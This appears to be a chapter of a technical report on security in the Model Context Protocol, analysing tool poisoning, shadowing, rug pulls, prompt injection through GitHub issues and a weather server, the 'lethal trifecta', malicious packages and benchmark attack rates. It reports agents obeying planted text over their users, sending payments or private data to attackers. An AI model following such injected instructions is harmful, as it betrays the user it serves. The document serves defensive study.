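In the first row, each remote call takes 200 times as long as a local one, but the whole task takes only about 10% longer. The best way to speed up the task is to involve the model less often, rather than move the tool closer. The example slightly understates how long the other two methods take, because a model needs more than 2 seconds to write a long script or 20 separate calls.

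Code execution makes a tool's distance important again. In the second row, the remote tool doubles the total time. For 1,000 invoices, the same script would take 204 seconds with a remote tool and 5 seconds with a local one. The generated functions for local and remote tools look the same, so the model has little reason to write a different script for the remote tool.

Running calls at the same time avoids most of the delay, but it works best for calls that only read data. Munjal describes an agent that adds the tags "urgent" and "vip" to the same record. If the calls run simultaneously, both may read an empty tag list, and each then saves a list with only its own tag. The second save overwrites the first, so one tag disappears without an error.

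Combining the calls into one request lets the server put them in order, but a lost reply then affects all of them. If the assistant pays 20 invoices with one call and the reply gets lost, it doesn't know which invoices, if any, were paid. The server can make a retry safe by storing a separate key for each invoice, so that it pays only those that are still open.

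## How can one server's text change what an agent does with the others?

An idempotency key stops the assistant from paying Harbour Dental twice, but it doesn't stop the assistant from paying someone else. Suppose the developer of `search_notes` adds a sentence to the tool's description about whom to name as the payee. The model reads this sentence and, when the user asks it to pay the dentist, puts a different name in its call to `send_payment`. The payment company receives a valid request from the user's account and carries it out exactly once. No reply is lost, and the attack works even if the model never calls `search_notes`.

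### Data for a program, text for a model

Birrell and Nelson's remote calls returned data to a program. If a mail server returned a message containing the words "delete all files", the program would store or display those words. A result could determine which part of the program ran next, but the programmer had written every part in advance.

The model reads a tool's result before writing the agent's next call, so the text can influence which tool the agent uses, what arguments it sends and what it tells the user. A tool's description can do the same. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) concludes that attacks through descriptions have "no analogue in traditional software".

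Older software had related problems. When Java programs exchanged objects, a sender's data could trigger code already installed on the receiver's machine. In *SQL injection*, a website inserts a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes part of that text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Models offer no equally strict separation. A host can mark where a tool result begins and ends, but the model reads the marks and the result as one sequence and may still follow an instruction in the result.

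### One context for every server

Separate address spaces and the privacy rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) limit what a server can read, but the server can still write to the context, where its definitions and results appear next to the text of every other server. The context therefore works like shared memory. In ordinary shared memory, a program can store a payee's name at a known location and reject changes from elsewhere. But a sentence about payments in the context can come from any server, and how much weight it gets depends on the model.

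*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) measured how often attacks succeed when an attacker controls one server. The success rate was 47.8% when that server was the only one connected and 78.3% when it was one of five. Blocking all data from passing between servers cut the success rate of cross-server attacks from 61.3% to 8.7%. But the agents then completed only 61.8% of their tasks instead of 94.2%, because many useful tasks depend on such transfers. For example, the assistant can't pay the dentist without copying the amount from a note into a payment.

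The three models in these tests date from 2024, so the rates don't describe current agents. The paper's figures for its main claim are also inconsistent. According to its summary, MCP raises success rates by 23–41% over the same tools without the protocol, but the increases in its results table range from 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points.

### Instructions in a tool's definition

In *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), published by Invariant Labs, a company that makes security software for agents, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer described attacks through tool definitions. They connected the coding assistant Cursor to two servers. One server was trusted and could send email. The other offered a tool for adding numbers, and the tool's description contained an instruction about email. Cursor then sent the user's emails to an address from that description, even when the user had named a different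 recipient. The change was visible in the agent's log only in the arguments of the email call.

Security researchers call this *tool poisoning*. When the text changes how the agent uses another server's tool, they also call it *shadowing*. The attack can work even if the adding tool runs correctly or never runs, so testing the tool's code would not reveal the attack.

### Definitions that change after approval

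A server can give a tool a harmless description at installation and change it later. Invariant Labs calls this a *rug pull*. Some hosts ask the user to approve a tool only at installation, so the approval still covers the new description, which the user has never seen. Beurer-Kellner and Fischer compare this to public package repositories, where an author can add harmful code to a later version of a package that people already trust.

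Birrell and Nelson's system happened to protect callers better against such changes, because a programmer had to rebuild the program to use a new version of an interface. An agent can start following new wording as soon as its host fetches the tool list again, without anyone rebuilding or reviewing anything.

If the new wording affects how the agent uses another server's tool, the user's log may show only calls to trusted tools. The user would see a payment through the payment company, with no sign that the notes program was involved.

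### Results that carry a stranger's text

A server can also relay hostile text without its operator doing anything wrong. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, offers an official MCP server for working with its *repositories*, or code projects. Anyone can report a problem in a public repository by opening an *issue*. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, Invariant Labs, May 2025) demonstrates how such an issue can expose private repositories.

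In one demonstration, researchers created an account with one public repository and several private ones, and connected it to Claude Desktop running Claude 4 Opus. They then opened an issue in the public repository that contained instructions for an agent. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read this one, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a *pull request*, a proposed change to the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

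The demonstration used data from a test account and doesn't show that anyone has stolen data this way. It also required someone to approve the agent's calls. Claude Desktop asks for confirmation by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow a tool.

The GitHub server worked correctly throughout. It returned an accurate copy of the issue, and the user had permission to read the private repositories and open a pull request. Invariant Labs therefore writes that this was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". In August 2025, GitHub (2025) announced that its server scans tool calls on public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. Such a scan would not have caught the salary leaked in the demonstration, because a salary is not a credential.

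The assistant's own tools can bring in a stranger's text in the same way. If the user saves web pages as notes, `search_notes` can return text that strangers wrote. Even `read_calendar`, which the assistant's maker wrote, may return an invitation from someone the user has never met. Trusting a tool's operator is therefore not a good reason to trust everything the tool returns.

| Where the text appears | Who can write it | When the model first reads it | Must the agent call the tool first? |
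|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | The server's developer | When the host loads the definition | No |
| Changed definition | Whoever controls the server at that time | After the host fetches the definitions again | No |
| Tool result | Anyone whose text the tool returns | After a call | Yes |

### The host as a confused deputy

The notes developer has no permission to move the user's money, but the host does, and it uses that permission for any call the model writes. This makes the host a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that overwrote the billing file for a customer. Willison (2025) also makes the connection to confused deputies, reasoning that models tend to trust any text that sounds convincing.

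The host has less protection than the compiler did. A Tymshare customer could choose the name of the file, but the compiler wrote only debugging information to it. Text in an agent's context can influence which operation the agent performs as well as the arguments it uses.

The host also has less information about where a request came from than the compiler's developers, who knew that the customer had supplied the name of the debugging file. When the model writes a call to `send_payment`, the host receives a payee and an amount, but no record of which text led the model to choose them. A call to pay "Harbour Dental Practice" is correct if the name came from the user's note, but the call would look exactly the same if the name came from the description of an unrelated tool, and the user may then lose 40 euros.

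The payment company can't detect the problem by checking credentials, because the request really does come from the user's assistant.

### The lethal trifecta

For attacks that steal data, Willison identifies three abilities that become dangerous when an agent has all of them:

- The agent can access private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning text that an attacker can write.
- It can send data to the outside world in a way the attacker can observe.

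An agent has what Willison calls the *lethal trifecta* when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Instructions in the untrusted content can make the agent collect the private data and send it out. If the agent lacks any of the three, that theft fails.

Suppose the user adds a fourth tool, `fetch_page`, which opens web pages. The tools then have these abilities:

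| Tool | Gives access to private data | Returns text from strangers | Sends data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_calendar` | Yes | Yes, in invitations | No |
| `search_notes` | Yes | Yes, in saved web pages | Not while it searches locally |
| `fetch_page` | No | Yes | Yes, in the address it requests |
| `send_payment` | No | No | A little, in the payee and amount |

No single tool has all three abilities, but the calendar and `fetch_page` have them together. Text in an invitation could lead the agent to put private appointments into a web address and request it with `fetch_page`, which would let the site's owner read them. A security team that reviewed each tool separately could reasonably approve them all and still approve an unsafe combination. Removing `fetch_page` would close this route without any change to the calendar.

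A single server can pose this risk, so counting servers doesn't measure it either. GitHub's server has all three abilities, because it can read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

It can also be hard to tell whether a tool sends data out. In July 2026, Willison described a weakness that Ayush Paul had found in Claude's tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had restricted the tool so that the model couldn't put private data into an address it had made up. But the model could still follow links on pages it had opened, and a site's owner could learn something from the links it chose. Paul used this to get a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since removed the tool's ability to follow such links.

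Companies usually fix problems like this by blocking the route by which data leaves their product. Willison argues that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, which MCP encourages. The company that makes a calendar tool doesn't know whether its users will also install a tool like `fetch_page`.

The trifecta doesn't cover every attack through text. An attack that makes an agent pay the wrong person requires untrusted text and a payment tool, but no private data. An agent that can't leak anything may still delete files or change records if untrusted text leads it to.

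### A weather server and a bank balance

In *Trivial Trojans* (July 2025), Croce and South demonstrated that cross-server theft takes little work. They changed fewer than 25 lines of code in an example weather server from MCP's documentation. The server still returned real forecasts, but it also had a new tool that sent data to a free public website. One of the researchers then connected it to Claude Desktop, along with a server for his personal Monzo bank account.

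This attack entered the context through a *prompt template*, a prewritten request that a server offers for the user to select. The template described the user's bank balance as necessary for personalized weather advice. When the author selected it, the agent read the balance from the banking server and sent it to the website, together with his location and the time. The model used one tool and then the other, and the two servers never communicated directly.

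Claude Desktop asked for permission before every call, including the one that sent the data out. Croce and South assumed that an ordinary user would agree, but the only user they tested was the author who had set up the attack. Their demonstration shows that the theft is possible and takes little effort, but they report no success rate, so it is unclear how many people would fall for it.

### Attack rates in 2025

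*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested poisoned descriptions on a larger scale, using 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and 1,348 test cases written with the help of language models. In each case, the model received the server's real tools, an ordinary user request and one extra tool, which had a poisoned description and never ran. An attack counted as successful if the model called one of the real tools to do what the poisoned description instructed.

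Across 20 model settings, attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, 72.8%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which openly refused most often, did so in less than 3% of cases. Attacks that changed an argument of a call the user wanted, such as the payee in `send_payment`, succeeded more often (46.7%) than those that made the agent perform an unrelated action (26.7% or 36.7%, depending on how they were triggered).

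More capable models were often easier to attack. Qwen3-8b followed 14.0% of the poisoned descriptions with its reasoning mode off and 41.8% with it on. Wang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

They also took attack text that an earlier benchmark had placed in tool results and moved it into tool descriptions. The moved text succeeded only 0.1% of the time against Qwen3-8b, even with reasoning on. Tool results are usually the newest text in the context and come after many tool descriptions, so a model's resistance to attacks through results may not predict its resistance to those through descriptions.

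Wang and colleagues recorded which calls the models wrote but didn't measure any harm from them. A real host might have blocked some of the calls, but their count also leaves out cases where the model called the poisoned tool itself, which could also be dangerous. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, many of which have since been replaced.

### Predicting weak tools from their descriptions

*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether a tool's name, description and argument schema are enough to predict that a tool on a non-malicious server will relay text from a third party. Outsiders often have no other information about the tool. Of 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry, 16.0% provided a remote address but neither a downloadable package nor a link to their source code.

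The researchers selected 177 tools from 20 popular servers, including those for GitHub, Slack and Notion. Their program used GPT-5.4 to work out where each tool's data might come from, whether an attacker could write some of it, and whether it could reach the model in a form that might contain instructions. The analysis cost an average of $1.65 per server. In separate controlled tests, the researchers confirmed that 95 of the tools were vulnerable.

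The program flagged 143 tools, including 94 of the 95 confirmed ones. But it flagged 81% of all the tools, and 143 tools picked at random would include about 77 of the 95. A simpler agent using the same model found 81 of the 95 and flagged only 98 tools. We can't calculate how many false alarms either method raised, because the researchers don't know whether the other 82 tools are all safe. Some of them couldn't be tested for ethical or practical reasons.

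The predictions work because the weakness often follows from a tool's purpose. Any tool that returns the comments on an issue has to return text that other people wrote, however well its developer wrote the code. The simpler agent tended to miss less obvious sources of untrusted text, such as pull request titles and user profile biographies. It treated these as trusted information from the platform, although other users can edit them.

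The source code also showed that 132 of the 143 flagged tools did nothing to remove or neutralize instructions in outside text. When the code ruled out a predicted attack, it was usually because the tool returned only something like an ID or a count, not because its developer had added a defense. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers put the trust boundary in the wrong place, treating a valid reply from GitHub as safe when they should ask who wrote the text inside it.

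The study has two limits. Zhang and colleagues call a tool vulnerable if a stranger's text can reach the model in a usable form, whether or not a particular model would follow that text. They also examined each tool separately, so their results don't cover the combinations of tools that the lethal trifecta describes.

### How well do newer models resist?

Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 18 models in July 2026 and actually ran the tools. They gave each agent a trusted server for working with files and web pages, and a hostile server with poisoned text. They repeated 45 attack scenarios with every model in 12 configurations, 11 of which used a *framework*, a software library that connects models to tools. After they excluded errors and unsupported combinations, attacks had succeeded in 22.9% of 9,215 tests. The results depended heavily on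 the model:

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models resisted attacks far better than older ones, but Mistral Large 3 did worse than its predecessor. Recognizing an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of its ten failures, Claude Sonnet 5 pointed out the prompt injection and then made the harmful call anyway.

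The overall rate of 22.9% includes incidents of different severity. In 255 tests, or 2.8% of the total, secret data reached the researchers' stand-in for an attacker's website. In another 487, the agent contacted the stand-in without sending the secret. In most of the remaining incidents, the agent passed the attacker's address to a tool on the hostile server, which recorded the call but sent nothing.

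None of the frameworks checked tool descriptions for hostile instructions. In nine of the 12 configurations, attacks succeeded between 23.4% and 26.1% of the time. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, a framework that has the model write code and presents tools as Python objects. Shaikh and Montaruli suspect that models have learned to resist attacks in ordinary tool definitions better than attacks in code. If so, the generated functions that save tokens could also make an agent easier to mislead, though results from one framework are weak evidence for this.

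The test's scenarios come from published attacks, so some models may have seen similar ones in training. Each test also consisted of a single request, whereas real conversations can be long.

Comparing attack success rates between studies is risky. In Wang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 was one of the most vulnerable models and followed 70.9% of the poisoned descriptions. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, attacks on a model with the same name succeeded 3.6% of the time. The studies used different scenarios and definitions of success, and may also have used different versions of the model.

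Developers have also reported low attack success rates for newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that instructions hidden in content that agents process succeeded in 2.94% to 3.77% of OpenAI's tests on the three GPT-5.6 models. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had the highest rate, failed on only about 0.05% of attacks delivered directly in chat. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap suggests that text from outside sources remains harder for models to handle safely.

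Willison reports on a test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026. None of the 720 attempted attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in an automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of up to about 0.4% would still be consistent with this result at 95% confidence. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if repeating a scenario always gives the same outcome, the limit rises to about 4%. Willison wants more independent confirmation and doubts that the mode could stop an attack through a malicious software package that the agent installs.

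### Persistent attackers and plausible tools

An attacker can also try more than once. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers a late-2025 test by the security company Gray Swan. A single attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 33.6%, and at least one of 100 in 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be over 99%, which suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others.

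Later models resist repeated attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded.

Models find it harder to resist attacks that contain no suspicious wording, because these attacks lack the strange instructions that a model can learn to distrust. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) measures how often models call malicious tools that web pages offer to agents. Attacks that relied on persuasive descriptions had average success rates of 0% to 59% against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two other attacks relied mainly on the malicious tool being available, and succeeded 94% and 100% of the time. Newer models were barely better than older ones at resisting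 these two.

### Who should check the text?

Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports about these weaknesses to four organizations, and all five were rejected. The replies disagreed about who is responsible:

- The maintainers of MCP's software kit answered that the host should review tool calls.
- LangChain, which makes the most widely used framework in the study, replied that its library should pass on descriptions exactly as it receives them. It was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation".
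- Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for AutoGen, its own agent framework, describes MCP servers as trusted.
- deepset, the company behind the framework Haystack, expects users to vet outside servers themselves, but promised to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

LangChain and the protocol's maintainers have a reasonable point, since a library can't determine which payments a user wants. But vetting servers would not have helped in the GitHub case, because the server was official and not malicious. The hostile text came from someone who had only opened an issue.

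## Does a server's location show how far it can be trusted?

A server's location is an unreliable guide to how far it can be trusted. Location affects how long a call takes and how it can fail, but whether a user can trust the server depends on who wrote it, who runs it and what it can reach. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), an industry group's list of threats, has one category for failures of network isolation and another for badly designed trust boundaries and privileges. Few users can vet every server they install, so they may rely on location anyway and assume that a program on their own computer is safer than a service on the internet.

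Local and remote servers can each be trusted or untrusted. A server is "trusted" here if the user already relies on its maker to handle the same data honestly. For example, companies store passwords and encryption keys in HashiCorp's program Vault. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* recommends allowing only local access to the server that connects Vault to AI applications. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, released a remote server for its customers in May 2025. Many of them already keep their project data on Atlassian's machines, so a call to the server gives Atlassian little new information.

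| | Trusted | Not trusted |
|---|---|---|
| **Local** | HashiCorp's server for Vault | `postmark-mcp`, a fake email package that copied its users' messages to its developer |
| **Remote** | Atlassian's server for its own customers | A test server with which security researchers ran commands on a computer that connected to it |

### What a local server can reach

When a host starts a local server, the operating system usually gives it the user's permissions. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) notes that such servers inherit the user's access to local files. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run" and that the stdio transport is not a sandbox.

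The host's privacy rules cover only the messages it sends. The host may send `search_notes` only a search term, but the program could still open the files where the host saves old conversations. The table compares what the makers of two of the assistant's tools could do if they were dishonest.

| | `search_notes`, on the laptop without a sandbox | `send_payment`, on the payment company's machines |
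|---|---|---|
| **Read** | Any file the user can open | The payee, the amount, the client's details and the company's own records of the user |
| **Change** | The user's files and settings | The user's payment account |
| **Send out** | Anything it can read, to any address the laptop can reach | Anything it has received or already holds |

A note search tool from an unknown developer may therefore endanger the user more than a payment company's tool. The payment company can still put the money at risk, because it controls the account wherever its machines are.

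Waldo and colleagues described a middle ground for programs on one computer. It makes a crash of `search_notes` easier to handle, but it doesn't show whether the program can be trusted. If the program sends the user's tax records to a stranger, the operating system detects no failure, because the program had permission to open the file and the network connection.

The fake email package shows how little code such a theft needs. Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. In September 2025, `postmark-mcp` appeared on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark was not involved and had not yet published its own MCP server on npm. According to the security company Koi, the impostor copied the code of Postmark's real server from GitHub and, in version 1.0.16, added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the impostor controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*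 (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists the same version.

The model could write a correct call, and the user could check its arguments and approve it, but the server's own code then added the extra recipient, too late for either to notice. The theft therefore didn't depend on prompt injection.

It is unclear how much email the package copied. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, and that these represented 300 organizations each sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But downloads are a poor measure of organizations. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which leaves about two days for developers to have come to rely on the package, as Koi says they had. The developer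 deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept working.

### Who is responsible for the launch command?

An outsider who can change the command that starts a local server may not need a malicious package. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, points out that the official MCP kits run whatever launch command the configuration contains. Some applications built on these kits let users, or even strangers, edit that configuration through a web page. Anyone who can edit it can run commands on the application's machine.

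OX Security ran commands on six live platforms and lists ten vulnerabilities in products that use MCP. It also got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 server registries. Its own figures are 150 million downloads, up to 200,000 vulnerable instances and about 7,000 publicly accessible servers.

OX Security asked Anthropic to change the protocol's design. OX says Anthropic declined, called the behavior "expected" and said developers are responsible for checking input. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the makers of FastMCP, a library for building servers, also replied that stdio starts a program by design. Anthropic did add a warning to its security policy that stdio adapters "should be used with caution". *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published by bdtechtalks, explains the reasoning behind these replies, which is that a universal standard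 should stay flexible, so it shouldn't restrict which programs developers can run.

The maintainers are right that software for starting programs has to run the command it receives. OX Security suggests a list of permitted commands, but this would leave a large gap because many local servers start through `npx`, which downloads and runs npm packages. A list that permits `npx` would also permit `postmark-mcp`. One of the ten vulnerabilities in the advisory gets around such a list through the arguments to `npx`.

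OX Security's argument about what developers expect is stronger. MCP also calls local programs "servers", so a developer who adds a form for connecting servers may not realize that the form also lets people run code.

### What a remote server can reach

A remote server starts with less access to the user's computer than a local one does. It can't open a file there unless software on the computer allows it to.

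One such program, `mcp-remote`, runs on the user's computer and connects hosts that support only local servers to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, in versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. The program didn't properly check a web address that the server supplied for signing in, so a malicious server could make the user's computer run commands. JFrog's researchers gained full control over the commands on Windows and more limited control on macOS and Linux. If the connection was unencrypted, an attacker on the same local network could run commands the same way, even if the server wasn't malicious.

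Version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation in July 2025.

The host treats `mcp-remote` as a local server because it launches the program and communicates with it over stdio. Only an address in the launch command shows that another machine answers every tool call. If the host labeled servers by their transport, it would label this one local, with no warning that the remote party could gain a local program's permissions.

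A trusted remote server can also expose data by mistake. Asana, which makes project-planning software, released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organization's data to users in another, and took the server offline. UpGuard (2025), which quotes Asana's notice to customers, reports no sign that attackers exploited the bug or that anyone viewed the exposed data. Asana notified customers on 16 June and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) gives Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

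These customers had already entrusted their data to Asana, and nothing suggests that the company was dishonest. The boundary between customers failed inside a server that neither the users nor their hosts could inspect. Running a server locally can remove this risk, because a program that has only one user's data cannot reveal another customer's.

### What large surveys of servers measure

Padilla looked for remote MCP servers in 11 sources, including package registries, certificate records and internet scans. Over four rounds in July 2026, 640 servers responded, and Padilla's software actively tested 414 of them. Padilla checked the most serious findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the maintainers. Of the 414 servers, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth, a standard for granting an application limited access to an account.

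A server without OAuth may still require a secret key, so the 91.8% figure doesn't show how many remote servers are open to anyone. Padilla counted the open servers in only one round, in which 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without any credential.

The sample also leaves out many well-protected servers. Padilla confirmed a server only if it accepted an opening request sent without credentials, and didn't test those that answered with an authentication error. The study therefore can't show how common OAuth is among all remote servers. It excludes local servers, and a single researcher carried it out.

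Some open servers have little to protect, such as those that provide public documentation. But Padilla also found 687 tools that required no credential and appeared to run system commands, based mainly on their names and descriptions. Anyone who found such a tool might be able to take over the machine behind it.

Padilla traces the lack of authentication to MCP's local origins. Over stdio, the operating system lets only the program that started a server send it requests, so the server doesn't need authentication. Over the web, anyone with the server's address can send requests. A developer can move a server from stdio to the web without changing the tools' code, but the server loses the operating system's protection unless the developer adds a replacement. Here, location transparency hides a change in trust from the server's own developer.

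A web address also doesn't reliably identify a server over time. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable three days later. Padilla warns that the same vulnerable code may reappear at a different address.

In *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the source code of 9,403 servers, so their sample isn't limited to servers reachable over the internet. They wrote a program that searched the code for eight types of mistake in cryptography, such as secret keys written directly into the code or encryption that doesn't detect tampering. Only 720 servers contained cryptographic code, and 142 of those (19.7%) misused it. Some contained working keys for paid AI services, so anyone who read the code could run up charges on the owner's account.

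The researchers confirmed all 142 cases by hand, but they also found mistakes in 5 of 100 servers that their program had passed. If those 100 all contained cryptographic code, the true rate would be closer to 24%. One registry, Smithery, accounts for 42% of the 142 cases, which the paper's summary wrongly describes as 42% of Smithery's servers being insecure. The misuse rate calculated from the paper's counts is 24.5% for both Smithery and Mcpmarket, the largest source in the sample.

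The program only reads code, so it can miss problems with keys and other values that a server creates while it runs. It also doesn't check for insecure connections or outdated libraries.

Both studies test for carelessness more than dishonesty, and neither method would have caught `postmark-mcp`. Padilla's scans can't reach local programs, and the other study's checks for cryptographic errors would miss a line of code that adds a recipient to an email.

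### Four questions instead of "local or remote"

An interface could tell users and models more by answering four questions about each server.

The first is who operates the code. For a remote server, this is the organization that runs it. A local server technically runs under the user's control, but its developer decides what it does, so the user needs to know the developer's name. That name has to come from a source other than the server, because an impostor can give any name. The Model Context Protocol project's security group lists as one of its topics how to establish that a server "is what it claims to be".

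The interface should also show what the code is allowed to do on the user's computer and in the user's online accounts. A local program confined to one folder may be able to do less harm than a remote service with full access to the user's email.

A server's location also doesn't show where data goes. Even an honest local email tool has to send every message to a remote service, so "local" is misleading here. The host can't track data after sending it to a server unless it also controls the server's network access. For a remote service, the user has to rely on the operator's statement about where the data goes.

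Finally, users need to know who can change the code. Local programs can have an advantage because a user can inspect one version and keep it. Anyone who stayed on version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` avoided the line that copied emails. The operator of a remote server can replace its code between two calls without changing the server's address or the tool's definition. A local program loses this advantage if it updates itself or takes its instructions from a website.

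For example, `read_calendar` and `search_notes` both run on the laptop, but the answers for them differ in every row:

| | `read_calendar` | `search_notes` | `send_payment` |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who operates the code?** | The assistant's maker | The user, with code from an independent developer | The payment company |
| **What permissions does it have?** | Those of the assistant | The user's file and network access, unless sandboxed | Access to the user's payment account |
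| **Where does data go?** | Back to the assistant | Back to the assistant, and possibly to any address the program contacts | To the payment company and anyone it shares data with |
| **Who can change it?** | The assistant's maker, through updates | The developer, through updates | The payment company, at any time |

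## Do labels and approval prompts make the boundary visible?

Since March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has let servers label their tools with annotations, which a host can use to decide when to ask the user for approval. These labels cover only part of what a user needs to know.

### Four hints about a tool's behavior

Besides a display title, the annotations consist of four true-or-false hints:

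| Hint | What `true` means | Value if missing | What a host may do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | `false` | Skip the approval prompt if `true` |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may delete or overwrite something, not just add to it | `true` | Show a warning before the call if `true` |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | `false` | Retry after a failure if `true` |
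| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with outside people or systems | `true` | Check the result for untrusted text if `true` |

The second and third hints matter only for tools that aren't read-only. The defaults are the worst-case values, so when a developer forgets a hint, a host that follows them will ask for approval too often.

The payment company could send these annotations with `send_payment`:

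```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
  "destructiveHint": false,
  "idempotentHint": false,
  "openWorldHint": true
}
```

The second value is defensible because a payment adds a transaction and deletes nothing. But the user may not get the money back, and *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts tools that move money as destructive. A host that asks for approval only when `destructiveHint` is true would pay the 40 euros without asking.

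None of the hints names the operator. `openWorldHint` comes closest to describing a trust boundary, but developers interpret it differently. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (March 2026) notes that "external" can mean outside the computer or outside a company's network. Nuri's guide *MCP Tool Annotations* (2025, updated October 2026) describes a server for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Nuri marks the server's tools as open-world because they contact an external system, but points out that OpenAI doesn't count a private workspace as open-world just because another company hosts it.

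### What use is a hint from a stranger?

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this question when he reviewed the original proposal. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what they would do with a flag they knew they couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

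As a compromise, the specification calls all annotations hints, requires clients to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them. The documentation for the protocol's C# SDK, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, is closer to Hosmer's position, since it says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers.

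A host could accept only the hints that make it more careful. A dishonest developer gains by marking a tool that deletes files as read-only, but has little reason to mark a harmless tool as destructive. However, the defaults already treat unlabeled tools as destructive, so a warning from an untrusted server adds almost nothing. The hints are most useful when they let a host skip an approval prompt, but the host has to trust the server to rely on them for that.

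According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients trust whatever the user has installed. By that standard, the fake email package `postmark-mcp` was trusted on every computer where someone had installed it.

### Who sets the hints, and who uses them?

*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) collected the definitions of 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official MCP registry. At least one hint was present on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher had supplied 45% of them and filled in every hint. Without that publisher's tools, the share fell to 52.8%. Only 3.1% of all tools were marked as capable of destructive actions.

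Whether a tool has hints seems to depend more on its developer's habits than on its risk. Afsar's *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled the registry at random and found 72 servers that annotated every tool, 122 that annotated no tools, and none that annotated only some. Yao and colleagues examined servers' source code and estimated that 70% of destructive tools had neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step of their own. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 88%.

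Companies that list servers in their directories have started to require hints. Anthropic's review criteria call for a title and either the read-only or the destructive hint, whichever applies. OpenAI requires three of the hints and a written justification for each. Missing annotations account for 30% of rejections from Anthropic's directory. These reviews give a hint some support from outside the server's developer, but the operator of a remote server can change its code afterwards. Anthropic's review wouldn't help with `send_payment`, because its directory doesn't accept servers that transfer money.

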